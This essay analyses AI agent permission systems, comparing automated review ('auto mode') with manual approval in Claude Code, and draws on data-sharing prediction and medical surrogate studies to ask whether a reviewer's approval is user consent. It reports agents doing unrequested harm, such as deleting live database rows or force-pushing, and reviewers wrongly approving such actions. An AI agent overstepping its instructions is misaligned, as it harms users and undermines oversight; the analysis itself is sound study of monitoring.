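In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

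Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who followed that advice would have put their highest-stakes sessions in the manual group, which could explain some of the gap even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

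The grading is another weakness, because the grading model had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action, which is close to the judgement the reviewer most often got wrong in March. If the grader accepted the same vague remarks as permission, it would have missed much of the harm that auto mode let through.

The gap appeared at every level of severity and is consistent with the experiment in which auto mode caught far more planted commands than testers did. But the gap alone is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

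### Predicting what the user would say

Auto mode looks for permission in what the user has said during the task. Another design predicts a user's next decision from their past ones. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 205 Americans, who imagined training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios on subjects such as travel, finance and health, each person decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of data. They could answer "always" or "never", or they could say yes or no for now and be asked again next time.

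A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier answers, age, education, sex and attitudes to privacy. It also received suggestions based on the answers of people with similar preferences.

| What the software had to go on | Correct predictions | Data shared against the person's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 past scenarios | 77.7% | 25.4% |
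| Decisions from 4 to 16 past scenarios | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The last column is the share of refusals that the software wrongly predicted as permission. The model without history (first row) was right slightly less often than a program that shared everything would have been, because about 69% of the answers were "always". But that program would have been wrong about every refusal, while the model correctly predicted about 69% of them.

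When the software was highly confident, 94.4% of its predictions were correct, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would have to answer the rest. Accuracy also varied widely between people. The software predicted every answer correctly for 13% of them, but its accuracy averaged 70% for the fifth it predicted worst. People whose answers differed more from one subject to another were generally harder to predict.

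Wu and colleagues tested the software only on "always" and "never" answers. These made up less than half of all answers on average, and in the rest, people asked to decide again next time. The 85.1% therefore measures how well the software predicts decisions that people were willing to make permanent, not whether it can recognise when someone wants to be asked.

Past decisions also may not reflect what people want. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. If someone shares a passport number for a domestic flight because they wrongly think the assistant needs it, software that learns from that decision may keep sharing the number on every later trip.

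### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. In most US states, a relative or another surrogate decides, and the usual standard is substituted judgment. The surrogate has to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else.

To test this, researchers ask patients what treatment they would want in imagined emergencies and ask their surrogates to guess the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe their 2006 review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and talking about the patient's preferences beforehand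 didn't help.

Newer research has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Some studies in that review found that surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss their wishes or values. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, the main effect of such conversations seems to be that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know. Auto mode's misses look similar, since the reviewer wrongly approved actions because of an earlier remark.

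Even these accuracy rates can make surrogates seem better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' decisions about whether to take a clot-dissolving drug for an imagined stroke. But only five of the 200 patients didn't want the drug, and surrogates identified just one of them. An automated reviewer's accuracy on an agent's requests can mislead in the same way, because most requests are harmless and the ones the user would refuse matter most.

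Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule, based on surveys of the American public, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. General patterns therefore predicted patients' wishes as well as people who knew them did, which supports Wu and colleagues' use of other people's answers.

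*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believe they should follow the patient's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. An automated reviewer might avoid this weakness because it doesn't grieve or fear losing a spouse. But the company that builds it has an interest in fewer interruptions and decides how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

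### Whether a reviewer's yes is the user's consent

If a user writes "force-push this branch" and the reviewer lets the agent do it, the user gave the consent and the reviewer only recognised it. This fits Dougherty's view that the scope of consent depends on the available evidence of what the person meant to permit.

Many actions have no such instruction behind them. When the reviewer allows one because it breaks no rule, the user has at most agreed to let the reviewer check the details. Users who never noticed that auto mode was the default have hardly agreed even to that. The reviewer's role is like that of an ethics committee under a biobank's broad consent, where donors agree to future research in general and the committee reviews each study. However, the committee is supposed to be independent of the researchers, while the same company usually supplies both the agent and its reviewer.

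Even an accurate prediction that the user would say yes isn't consent. A surgeon who correctly guesses that an awake patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Medicine accepts substituted judgment, in which a surrogate decides as the patient would have, because the patient can't answer. An agent's user usually can, and can also see and correct a prediction before the agent acts on it.

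Predictions could still help decide which questions to ask and which answer to suggest. Using them to pause or refuse is also easier to justify than using them to go ahead, because a wrong refusal usually delays the user only briefly, while a wrong disclosure is permanent. Wu and colleagues likewise intend users to keep control over whether to accept the software's decisions.

Surrogates seem to want the same arrangement. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else supported software that predicts a patient's wishes. A common view, however, was that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. The other five would not use it, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than likely choice.

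### Opacity, inconsistency and control

Users often can't tell why a reviewer blocked something. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason they see is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the model scores each action instead of writing an explanation. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting users print the full rules and find the exact command in the conversation. Codex's reviewer does give a reason, and OpenAI publishes its default policy. Approvals are a bigger problem for consent, though, because Claude Code lists recent denials for the user to review but simply runs the actions its reviewer allows.

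An AI reviewer may also judge similar requests differently. Trębacz and colleagues accept this inconsistency in exchange for a system that can weigh context, and say that the system can't guarantee security. Software updates also change what a reviewer allows. Claude Code's reviewer used to block every direct push to a project's main branch, but later versions allow ordinary pushes there by default. A user who chose auto mode before that change now lets the agent do more without having decided to.

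People are also inconsistent, and Anthropic's testers became much worse as their sessions went on. The better reply is that users can take the most important decisions away from the reviewer, because their ask and deny rules apply before it sees an action. For the conference trip, an equivalent rule could send every payment to the user and leave the receipts to the reviewer.

This answers much of the complaint that users have no control, at least for people who know how to write such rules. Users can also describe in ordinary language what the reviewer should block or allow, but it is easy to make a mistake. If they edit the settings file and leave out the entry for the built-in rules, their own rules replace the whole built-in list. The app's menu prevents this by adding the entry automatically.

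Anthropic's published error rates for automated review come from Claude Code, but most people who use Claude's other apps aren't programmers. The rates measure how often a reviewer catches an agent exceeding its instructions in programming work, such as force-pushing when asked to "clean up the PR". They don't cover personal tasks, where an agent asked to "tell the organisers when I arrive" might also mention a medical appointment.
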